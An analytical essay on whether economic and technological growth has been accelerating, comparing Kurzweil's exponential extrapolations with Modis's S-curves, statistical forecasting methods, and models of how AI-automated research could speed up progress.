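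Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He asks whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years. If so, the industrial revolution was part of a long trend that might continue. Otherwise, the world may have gone through a single transition from one growth rate to another, and we would have less reason to expect a second transition.

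The early population estimates in Kremer's table are too uncertain to establish that growth accelerated before 1500. The table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the population in AD 1 was really 231 million, growth was the same in both periods. An error of that size is plausible because only a few states, such as Rome and China, took censuses at the time.

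Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population up to 1700. His confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, but also values that would mean substantial acceleration.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that bad data should leave people uncertain rather than move them towards a single break. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to be useful. But growth kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and he thought a sequence of separate exponentials fitted that period very badly. A continuous process with random shocks is also simpler than one with several unexplained jumps.

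Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce gradually rising growth, so the data after 1500 are consistent with both views. He finds a break plausible because industrial societies differ from farming societies in so many ways, including fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. In one account he describes, a trade boom raised English wages, and the combination of expensive workers and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines. Christiano responded that many separate causes would normally produce a gradual change unless something made them all happen together.

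Roodman also replied, in the comments under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was exactly proportional to size, although any positive exponent on size leads to a singularity. But he found Garfinkel's archaeological evidence for regional bursts of growth convincing enough to say that acceleration may be "best seen as episodic". He added that this wouldn't rule out another burst, since Hanson's episodes lead to an even more dramatic forecast.

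Garfinkel is right on the most important point, that the data can establish that growth is far faster now than in ancient times but can't show a continuous acceleration before about 1500. Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the accelerating pattern in his writing about the future, calls it a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which seems generous for the first ten thousand years.

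### Steady growth since 1870 and the case for AI

GDP per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, which is odd if output has accelerated for so long. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson explains both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth with a feedback loop like Kremer's. More ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they got richer.

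Growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising while ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Davidson gives this explanation a probability of about 75%. It implies that as population growth slows this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will income per person.

He nevertheless thinks that advanced AI could restore the acceleration. Roodman's report gives a simple example of how this might work. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it invests enough to double all four, output quadruples, because twice the resources are also twice as productive. The economy can then pay for four times the investment, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output increases ninefold, from 4 to 36.

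The example works only if the economy can use its output to produce more labour. Greater wealth no longer makes human populations grow faster, but companies can build more computers. If AI systems could do nearly all the work of people, including research, extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. He considers it plausible by 2100, though far from certain, and considers stagnation highly plausible too.

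This argument is better than extending a curve because it identifies what ended the old acceleration and what could replace it. It also makes the forecast conditional, since faster chips or better software wouldn't be enough if people still had to do much of the work.

A serious objection based on that condition is that even a few essential tasks that still need people could hold back the whole economy, however fast other tasks improve. Davidson takes seriously both this possibility and the evidence that research yields less and less for each extra researcher. Another objection is that no part of the economy has yet grown explosively. Even the American computer and electronics industry, which grew 22% a year before 2007, fell short of his threshold for explosive growth.

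Economists who have made forecasts for this century don't expect growth anywhere near 30%. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, and their average estimate was 2.1%. He points out that the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and never asked about explosive growth or AI. Their answers are therefore good evidence about growth if the recent trend continues, but weaker evidence about whether a technology could end that trend.

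The long record can also support the opposite forecast. A reader commenting on *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post in favour of the accelerating trend, notes that the world economy grew by about 6% a year around 1965 and has since slowed to about 3.5%, despite doubling three times. On a hyperbola, growth should have sped up with each doubling. The reader suggests that a slowdown over so many doublings has no precedent and that growth may already have peaked. Poor data could hide earlier slowdowns, so the claim about precedent is hard to check. But the recent slowdown falls in the best-measured part of the series, and anyone who expects growth to accelerate again has to explain why it would do so now.

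## Fitting and extending the curves

To forecast from a growth series, forecasters fit a curve to it and extend the curve past the last figure. Kurzweil's straight line on a log plot fits US GDP up to 2000 very closely, but by 2025 GDP was 29% below a simple extension of the trend. A close fit is therefore a poor guide to how well a curve will predict, and much of the dispute over Kurzweil's series is about what other guide to use.

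### Why a high r-squared proves little

The usual measure of fit, r-squared, compares two sums:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the fitted curve) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

In a series that grows for decades, the early figures lie far below the average and the late ones far above it, so the sum of squared distances from the average is huge. Almost any rising line comes much closer to the data than the average does, so its r-squared will be near 1 even if it has the wrong shape.

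Suppose an economy grows by 4% a year for 25 years, by 3% for the next 25 and by 2% for the last 25. It ends up less than half as large as it would have been at a steady 4%. A straight line on a log plot still fits the whole period with an r-squared of about 0.98. If growth speeds up instead, from 2% to 3% to 4%, the r-squared is the same. An analyst therefore can't tell from the r-squared whether growth is steady, slowing or accelerating, which is the main question about Kurzweil's series.

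The line is much less accurate as a forecast. It rises by about 3% a year, so it is nearly a fifth too high in year 75. If the economy keeps growing at 2%, the line will be about 50% too high by year 100.

A chart of the errors would have shown that the economy is below the line for roughly the first 17 years, above it for the next 42 and below it again for the last 17. Independent errors would change sign dozens of times in 75 years. Such long runs mean either that the curve has the wrong shape or that the errors are correlated, as they usually are in economic data because booms and depressions last for years.

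Correlated errors also make a trend look more certain than it is, because standard formulas treat each yearly figure as independent evidence. If 90% of each year's error carries over into the next, 75 yearly figures estimate the average only about as well as four or five independent ones would. When errors never fade, a series with no tendency to rise or fall can drift far enough to look like a trend. Across many such random series, fitted straight lines account for 60% of the variation.

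The fitted growth rate also depends on the dates chosen. In the example, a line through the first 25 years shows 4% growth and a line through the last 25 shows 2%, and both fit perfectly. Extended over the following fifty years, the first line rises sevenfold and the second 2.7-fold. Similarly, US GDP grew by 3.5% a year from 1929 to 2000, but by 4.2% a year from 1933, the bottom of the Depression, to 2000.

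### Modis's S-curves

Modis criticises Kurzweil for relying on r-squared. He points out that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, though neither fits the other well. His example doesn't quite apply, because a fitting procedure chooses the slope and height that bring the line closest to the data. But he is right that Kurzweil's wide, straight band on the GDP chart hid a gentle bend.

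Modis thinks that all natural growth follows logistic curves, or S-curves. In his account, growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much is still to come. A rumour, for example, spreads slowly when few people know it and slowly again when few people don't. How late such a curve parts from the exponential it first follows depends on *p*, the share of the ceiling reached so far. The exponential is higher than the S-curve by

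gap = p / (1 − p)

An exponential curve exceeds a logistic curve with the same early growth by about 1% when the logistic curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, 15% when it has reached 13%, 25% when it has reached 20% and 100% at the halfway point.

Modis expects most readers to accept a 15% gap as a clear difference, which puts the ceiling at about 7 times the current level, or 7.7 times by the formula. A year later, *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth* (Modis, 2013) used the same figures with a 25% threshold, which gives a factor of 5. With data good enough to reveal a 5% gap, the factor would be 21. The result depends mainly on how large a gap the analyst requires.

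This calculation sets a minimum for the remaining growth, although Modis needs a maximum. A series that still looks exponential has reached less than 13% of its ceiling, so it could grow by 7.7 times or by a million times. For the maximum, Modis relies on a different argument. He says that a process with less than 10% of its growth behind it can't yet have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling is still at the mercy of rabbits. He then looks for Kurzweil's "knee" in three series:

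- US oil production was at 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses for personal transport.
- World population was at 8% when its growth took off in the nineteenth century.
- The number of transistors on a microprocessor was at about 12.5% when Modis wrote in 2012.

These shares imply ceilings of 8 to 14 times the level at the knee. Together with the 15% threshold, they produce Modis's range of roughly 7 to 14 times. He chose the date of each knee by judgement. The third case is also circular, because he got the 12.5% by accepting Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which would multiply the number of transistors by at most eight.

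### How Modis's forecasts turned out

S-curves can predict well. Modis fitted one to the share of American deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988, when some forecasters feared a catastrophe. The curve levelled off at 2.3%, and the actual share followed it closely for the next seven years, before new drugs brought the share down.

His other forecasts have done worse. If the total amount of oil produced follows an S-curve, yearly output must keep falling after the halfway point. American output fell for most of the period from 1970 to 2008, but fracking reversed the decline, and in 2018 output passed its 1970 record. Transistor counts also passed their expected ceiling. Modis cited Intel's 2012 Poulson processor, with 3.1 billion transistors, as a sign of the slowdown. The expected ceiling was eight times that number, or about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 laptop chip, has 92 billion,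 although some of them belong to graphics circuits that Poulson doesn't have.

In the 2012 chapter, Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to US GDP and compared them by chi-squared, which divides each squared error by the expected value and adds up the results. The S-curve fit better, scoring 1112 against 3250 for the exponential.

The S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. An exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve can never fit worse. One extra parameter would be very unlikely to cut chi-squared by two thirds if the yearly errors were independent. GDP errors aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks, but growth did slow after 2000 and the S-curve fits that slowdown. The better fit doesn't show that GDP has a ceiling, because a curve on which growth falls to 2% a year and stays there forever could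 also fit better than the exponential.

Modis forecast that GDP growth would slow progressively from 2013. Growth averaged 2.4% a year both from 2010 to 2019 and from 2019 to 2025.

In his 2013 paper, Modis turned to GDP per person and added a fourth parameter, a constant that shifts the whole curve up or down. In current dollars, the curve had a ceiling of about $63,800, and the United States had covered 78% of the distance to it by 2012. He forecast that growth would fall to 1.1% a year by 2020 and 0.5% by 2030. GDP per person passed the ceiling in 2019 and was about $86,000 in 2024. He also expected consumer prices to begin a gentle decline, but they kept rising.

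The inflation-adjusted curve has held up better. Its formula predicts a 28% rise in GDP per person from 2005 to 2024, and World Bank figures show 27%. But the formula also predicts that annual growth would slow from 1.3% in 2013 to 1.1% in 2024, and actual growth didn't slow. It averaged 1.6% in the 2010s and 1.8% from 2019 to 2024.

Modis wrote in 2012 that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population. He expected it to level off at 33% within ten years outside the United States and the European Union. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet, and about three quarters of the world's population did in 2025. Modis also expected a second S-curve, mainly in Africa, China and India, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users worldwide roughly doubled in the ten years after he wrote. The possibility of a second curve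 also makes such forecasts hard to test, because supporters can treat any figure above the predicted ceiling as the start of the next curve.

The ceiling is the least certain part of an S-curve when most of the data come from before the midpoint. Modis's two S-curves for world population show how uncertain it can be. The one for 1900 to 2009 flattens out during this century. The other, fitted to the population since the time of Christ, has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, but he also says it was 23% complete, which would put the ceiling nearer 26 billion. Whichever ceiling he meant, he estimates an error of up to 75% in either direction. For GDP per person in China and India, he considered it unrealistic to estimate the error at all, because growth there still looked exponential.

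### Successive paradigms

The recovery of American oil production illustrates Kurzweil's reply to the S-curve argument well. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he predicts that transistors will stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. But he argues that the succession of paradigms "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential", and he expects three-dimensional circuits to come next. His charts of computer memory and communications show growth levelling off and then picking up again.

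Kurzweil also argues that technological growth shouldn't stall like that of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they have eaten the available food. He says technological evolution draws on a growing stock of methods and on human ingenuity in changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but in his models technology doesn't reach it this century.

Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on how much each paradigm improves performance and how long it lasts, not just on new paradigms continuing to arrive. If each paradigm improves performance tenfold and lasts ten years, average growth is 26% a year. If each still brings a tenfold gain but they last 10, 15 and 20 years in turn, growth falls from 26% to 17% to 12%. For growth to accelerate, each paradigm must bring a larger gain or last a shorter time than the one before.

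Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves fits inside a large one, which also levels off. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for instance, took three centuries and came in four phases, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In his construction, the small curves are shortest at the beginning and end of the large one and longest in the middle. His rule of thumb, based on this pattern, is that a technology is about 87% exhausted if new models replace old ones about three times as often as they used to.

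When new products arrive faster, Kurzweil sees acceleration, while Modis sees a sign that the technology is nearly used up. The size of each step could help show who is right, because in Modis's construction the last steps are small as well as short. Kurzweil's data on twentieth-century computers don't fit that pattern, because speed per dollar doubled more and more quickly as one paradigm replaced another.

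Modis and Kurzweil both accept that there is a ceiling somewhere, but neither can tell from the data where it is. A large S-curve looks as exponential in its early stages as a small one, so Modis's answer doesn't show that the ceiling is close. Kurzweil's reply has a similar weakness, because he gives no rule for telling in advance which series will stop rising. The top speed of human travel, for example, rose as new paradigms took it from horses to rockets, and then stopped rising.

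### Tuomi and the computing data

Computing is Kurzweil's strongest case, but the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether computing's record was as regular as people believed. The two were due to debate the law of accelerating returns at a conference in 2003, according to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003).

Moore's law is the best-known version of the computing trend. Tuomi shows in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law's meaning kept changing. In 1965 Moore wrote that the number of components on chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years and applied it to the most complex chips. By the 1980s people were quoting a doubling time of 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied that figure to processing power and then to computing power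 per dollar.

Tuomi tested these versions on Intel's microprocessors. The first had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. If the number had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more than it did. Growth was also uneven. The number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The number then jumped, largely because Intel began putting memory on the same chip as the processor. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with built-in memory, released a few months later, had 19 million.

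He also explains how the choice of dates on a chart can make a trend look smoother. The 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but shipments suggest that it was cheapest to make around 1983. An analyst could defend either date. If the true trend is a doubling every two years, moving a chip by seven years has the same effect as changing its figure elevenfold. Moving every chip by the same amount wouldn't change the slope, but moving only some of them can straighten the line.

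Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law was never valid is too strong. Transistor counts had grown nearly 19,000-fold by the Pentium 4, and doubling every two years would have given that chip about 52 million transistors, only a quarter more than it had. His evidence is stronger against the idea of a precise law, and against any claim that transistor counts were accelerating, since their doubling time got longer for most of the period.

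Kurzweil partly answered this in the 2001 essay, arguing that transistor counts are too narrow a measure. He preferred speed per dollar, which also reflects improvements in computer design. Tuomi objects to such measures because processing power has no fixed definition. Chip makers design for different tasks, and the programs that test speed have changed so often that old and new scores aren't comparable. These problems make short-term comparisons unreliable, but they are small beside the growth in computing over a century. Other researchers, including Nordhaus, have also found that computing grew faster than exponentially over long periods. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) cite Nordhaus's study as a reason to trust a steady exponential for only about 50 years.

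### Forecasts with error bars

The best way to judge a forecasting method is to fit the curve to data up to some past year and compare the forecast with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, testing six formulas for the fall in unit cost against data for 62 technologies, including transistors and beer.

The two most successful formulas were Moore's law and Wright's law. In its general form, Moore's law has cost falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling with the total number of units ever made:

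cost = B · x^(−w)

Here *x* is cumulative production, and *B* and *w* are constants for each technology. If every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% a year. So when production grows exponentially, Wright's law implies Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Wright's law made only slightly better forecasts than Moore's law, with a larger advantage over long periods.

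This near-tie matters for Kurzweil because the formulas suggest different causes. Under Moore's law, progress comes with the passage of time, but under Wright's law it depends on people buying more and more of the product, and it will slow when demand does. The historical data can't separate the two, so they don't show that progress would continue regardless of demand. Many other technologies also improved exponentially, though more slowly than computing.

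A third formula, which combines Wright's law with Moore's, fitted the past well but made such poor forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. It had enough adjustable parameters to match chance variations in the old data, a problem known as overfitting. An analyst choosing among the six formulas by r-squared alone might well have picked it.

**The random walk.** Nagy and colleagues fitted trend lines, which assume that a technology returns to its trend after a good or bad year. Solar power shows the drawback. Its cost had recently risen, so their forecast for the very next year dropped abruptly back to the line. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that every shock is permanent and that the technology continues from wherever it is. This is a random walk with drift:

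log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and it is negative if costs are falling. To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst starts from the latest figure and adds μ for each year. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the expected squared error is about

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

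The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second accounts for error in the estimated drift, which affects the forecast more the further ahead it goes. More data reduce only the second term.

Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks were correlated, so a bad year tended to make the next one worse than usual too. Once the model allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones.

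Their forecast for solar panels shows how much this matters. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. The central forecast for 2030 was about $0.15, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.18. The chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 was about 5%, but it would have been about 1% if the shocks had been independent. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about $0.10 per watt, well below the central forecast for that year but inside the range.

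Two features of the study limit its support for Kurzweil's law. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Their method therefore applies to technologies already known to be improving. They also found that fast-improving technologies had larger shocks, so forecasts are least certain for the technologies that matter most to Kurzweil. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year with typical shocks of 24%, while both figures were 2% for milk.

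The same formula can put error bars on Kurzweil's GDP chart. Suppose a forecaster in 2000, when the BEA index stood at 71.9, had used 50 years of data with growth of 3.5% a year and typical shocks of 2.5 percentage points. The central forecast for 2025 would have been about 172. If the shocks were as correlated as those in technology costs, the 95% range would have run from 113 to 261, or from 1.8% to 5.3% growth a year. The actual figure of 122 is near the bottom of that range. If the growth rate had doubled every decade, the index would have passed 360. The range therefore includes a marked slowdown but excludes the acceleration he forecast.

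*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) extended the error bars to Wright's law. When either Wright's law or Moore's law overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

*From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to rockets. If the mass launched into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010, the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040. The starting date is 2010 because a statistical test showed that costs began to fall faster around then. The paper also reports forecasts based on the last 10 and 30 years. This is better than presenting a single line, because readers can see how much the starting date matters.

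The regularities are much weaker for whole economies. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same family of formulas to 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017, with mixed results. One formula had the rate of progress doubling in about five years, while Wright's law suggested that slow learning would delay the doubling by 18 years. Formulas that give similar results for the price of solar panels can give very different results for a country's technology as a whole, which is closer to what the law of accelerating returns describes.

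### The same dispute over AI trends

Since 2025 forecasters have had much the same argument about AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but every 3.5 months when measured from 2024. The 3.5-month figure is based on few data points.

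*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, used METR's results in one of its forecasts of when AI would outperform human programmers. Its forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth in the time horizon and about 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the faster case, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles in 4.5 months, then doubles again in about 4.1.

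The physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this assumption implies. The time needed for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

time = 4.5 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, the sum approaches 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The date doesn't depend on the starting level, so a model that could handle only tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon in the same month. Modis's exponential fit to his milestones had the same property.

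The table compares this curve with two steady exponentials that also start at 15 minutes.

| Months from start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 minutes | 1.8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 20 | 1.8 hours | 13 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 | 4.9 hours | 95 hours | 344 hours |
| 40 | 13 hours | 689 hours | 474,000 hours |
| 45 | 22 hours | 1,900 hours | infinite |

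The last two columns are almost equal after 20 months, roughly the time from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to December 2026. By then, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That looks closer to the two faster columns than to the slow one, although "often" may mean less than 80% of the time. It doesn't help us choose between steady and accelerating growth, but those two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 700 after another 20 months.

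A forecaster therefore needs a reason for the faster curve that doesn't come from the data. The AI Futures Project suggested that long tasks need few skills beyond those for slightly shorter ones, so that going from one month to two is easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubts this, partly because models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. He also objects that the original model treated the 10% as certain, although it largely determines the result. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months instead of 45. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms, and a revised model allowed for uncertainty in the percentage.

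One disputed point closely resembles Tuomi's about the dating of chips. Companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 after about one. The AI Futures Project took the shrinking delay as a reason to expect acceleration. But METR dates models by their release, so a shrinking delay puts the data points closer together and makes progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

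An S-curve is just as hard to rule out. If the horizon had reached 5% of its ceiling, it would be only about 5% below an exponential, a gap far too small to detect in METR's data. An exponential that doubled every 7 months would pass that ceiling two and a half years later.

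## From faster computing to faster economic growth

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil gave a reason to expect growth rates to rise that doesn't depend on extrapolating past trends. Better computers help engineers design still better computers, and he expressed this in a short set of equations. The equations cover only computing, so his case also needs a second step, from faster computing to faster growth in output. Each step depends largely on one number: how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the growth of knowledge in the first, and how easily information can replace labour and materials in the second.

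### The equations of 2001

Kurzweil uses *V* for computing power per dollar and *W* for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

where dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Twice the knowledge makes computers twice as powerful, and twice the power makes knowledge grow twice as fast. Writing *k* for c₁ · c₂ and W₀ for the starting stock of knowledge, the two equations combine into

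dW/dt = k · W, so W = W₀ · e^(kt)

This is exponential growth at the constant rate *k*, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law".

His chart of 49 calculators and computers bent upward, however, so he added a third quantity, spending on computing. If spending grows at a constant rate *n*, and knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power that people buy, then

dW/dt = k · e^(nt) · W

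The growth rate of knowledge is now k · e^(nt), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ · e^((k/n)(e^(nt) − 1))

This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil says. But the solution he printed is a different curve:

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential of *t* squared. Its growth rate rises by the same number of percentage points every year. If the rate is 10% in year 10, it is 20% in year 20 and 80% in year 80. A double exponential with the same rates in years 10 and 20 would have a growth rate of 1,280% in year 80.

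The mistake doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts for computing, because he made them with a separate formula that he fitted to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This one is a true double exponential. It produces his essay's predictions that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

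The fitted formula does raise a problem for the model. In the formula, the growth rate of computing power rises 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2% a year, and so doubles every 57 years. In the model, that growth rate rises as fast as spending on computing. Spending rose much faster than 1.2% a year in the twentieth century, since the industry barely existed in 1900. If spending rose 10% a year, the growth rate should have doubled every seven years. Extra spending must have produced less extra knowledge than Kurzweil assumed. Kling's projection required the growth rate of productivity to double every decade, but even the growth rate of computing power didn't double that fast.

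### One exponent

Kurzweil describes his first equation as conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If one invention doubles a computer's speed and another triples it, together they make it six times as fast. His second equation is less conservative, because it assumes that a given amount of computing power adds the same amount of knowledge no matter how much engineers already know. Researchers may instead make the easiest discoveries first.

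A more general equation allows for both effects:

dW/dt = c · W^p

The exponent *p* is high if existing knowledge makes new discoveries much easier, and low if the remaining discoveries get harder. Kurzweil's model is the case where *p* is exactly 1. For any other value, if growth starts at the rate *g*, the solution is

W = W₀ · (1 + (1 − p) · g · t)^(1/(1 − p))

The table shows how many times its starting level *W* reaches if it initially grows by 5% a year.

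| p | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 12 | falls to 1.4% by year 100 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 58 | falls to 3.3% by year 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12 | 148 | stays at 5% |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 18 | 1,024 | reaches 10% by year 100, infinite in year 200 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | none | none | infinite in year 40 |

When *p* is above 1, *W* becomes infinite after 1/((p − 1) · g) years. When it is below 1, growth continues but slows. After 20 years, the curves for *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 1.1 are only about 10% apart, a gap that ordinary fluctuations could hide. After 100 years, the curve for 1.1 is nearly 18 times as high.

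The effect of growing resources depends on *p* too. Suppose *p* is below 1 and research spending grows at a constant rate *n*. The growth rate of knowledge then settles at

n / (1 − p)

If spending grows 5% a year and *p* is 0.5, knowledge eventually grows at a steady 10% a year. Exponentially growing spending then produces only ordinary exponential growth, without Kurzweil's "second level". His double exponential requires *p* to be 1, a value he assumed without testing.

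### Research effort and its results

The economist Charles Jones put this exponent at the centre of a model of economic growth in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write his equation as

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and 1 − β replaces *p*. If *p* were 1, more researchers would permanently raise the growth rate. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, yet productivity growth hadn't risen.

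Economy-wide figures are a crude test, because growth could stall for reasons unrelated to research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and two colleagues therefore looked at individual industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces. They found that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling sharply. Doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity for semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year.

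These numbers give a rough value of *p* for chips. Doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year, and keeping that rate constant required about 6.8% more researchers each year. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1, then

p = 1 − 6.8/35 ≈ 0.8

This is not far below 1, but the effect grows over time. The number of researchers, growing at 6.8% a year, takes about 43 years to increase 18-fold. If it had stayed constant over that period, chip density would have grown about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold. By the end, chip density would have been doubling about every eight years.

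The exponent is much lower for the whole economy. According to Griliches, American companies' research spending grew by about 5% a year after inflation between 1954 and 1987. With productivity growth of 2% a year, *p* would be 1 − 5/2, or −1.5. Some of the extra money paid for higher salaries rather than more research, but even if half of it did, *p* would be about −0.25. A negative value means discoveries get harder faster than existing knowledge makes them easier. The estimate is very rough because it leaves out public research and assumes that research drives productivity, but it is far below 1.

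Bloom and colleagues, much like Davidson, explain steady growth by rising research effort that offsets falling research productivity. A straight line for chips on Kurzweil's charts can therefore appear when companies hire ever more researchers to do work that keeps getting harder, even without a feedback in which each generation of technology improves the next at a constant percentage rate. In that case, the line will bend when companies stop adding researchers.

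### When AI does the research

All these estimates come from a period when people did the research. Better technology could give researchers better tools, but it could increase their number only indirectly, as in Kremer's account of earlier history, where technology fed a larger population. AI could create a faster feedback of this kind, because doubling the efficiency of AI software would let the same computers run twice as many automated researchers.

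In Jones's equation, research labour *L* would then grow in proportion to technology *A*, which gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1 − β + λ)

The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this as the "returns to research effort", *r*, which equals λ/β in this equation. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of automated researchers grows fast enough.

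Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers at AI companies, cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range once AI did all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimates come from limited historical data, in which human researchers produced most of the progress.

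The need for experiments and the time it takes to train models may well be obstacles too. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the available data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however quickly AI systems produce ideas for improvements.

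Tasks that still need people set another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that an economy could do with unlimited computing power:

maximum research = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

*L* is the number of human researchers, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ at 0.5, AI that can do half the tasks raises research capacity at most fourfold, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most 100-fold. This ceiling rises when AI can do more kinds of task, but not when software becomes more efficient. Efficiency gains are still necessary, because without them the number of automated researchers stays fixed.

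According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But a company whose AI writes 80% of its code isn't necessarily progressing five times as fast, because researchers must still choose, test and check ideas.

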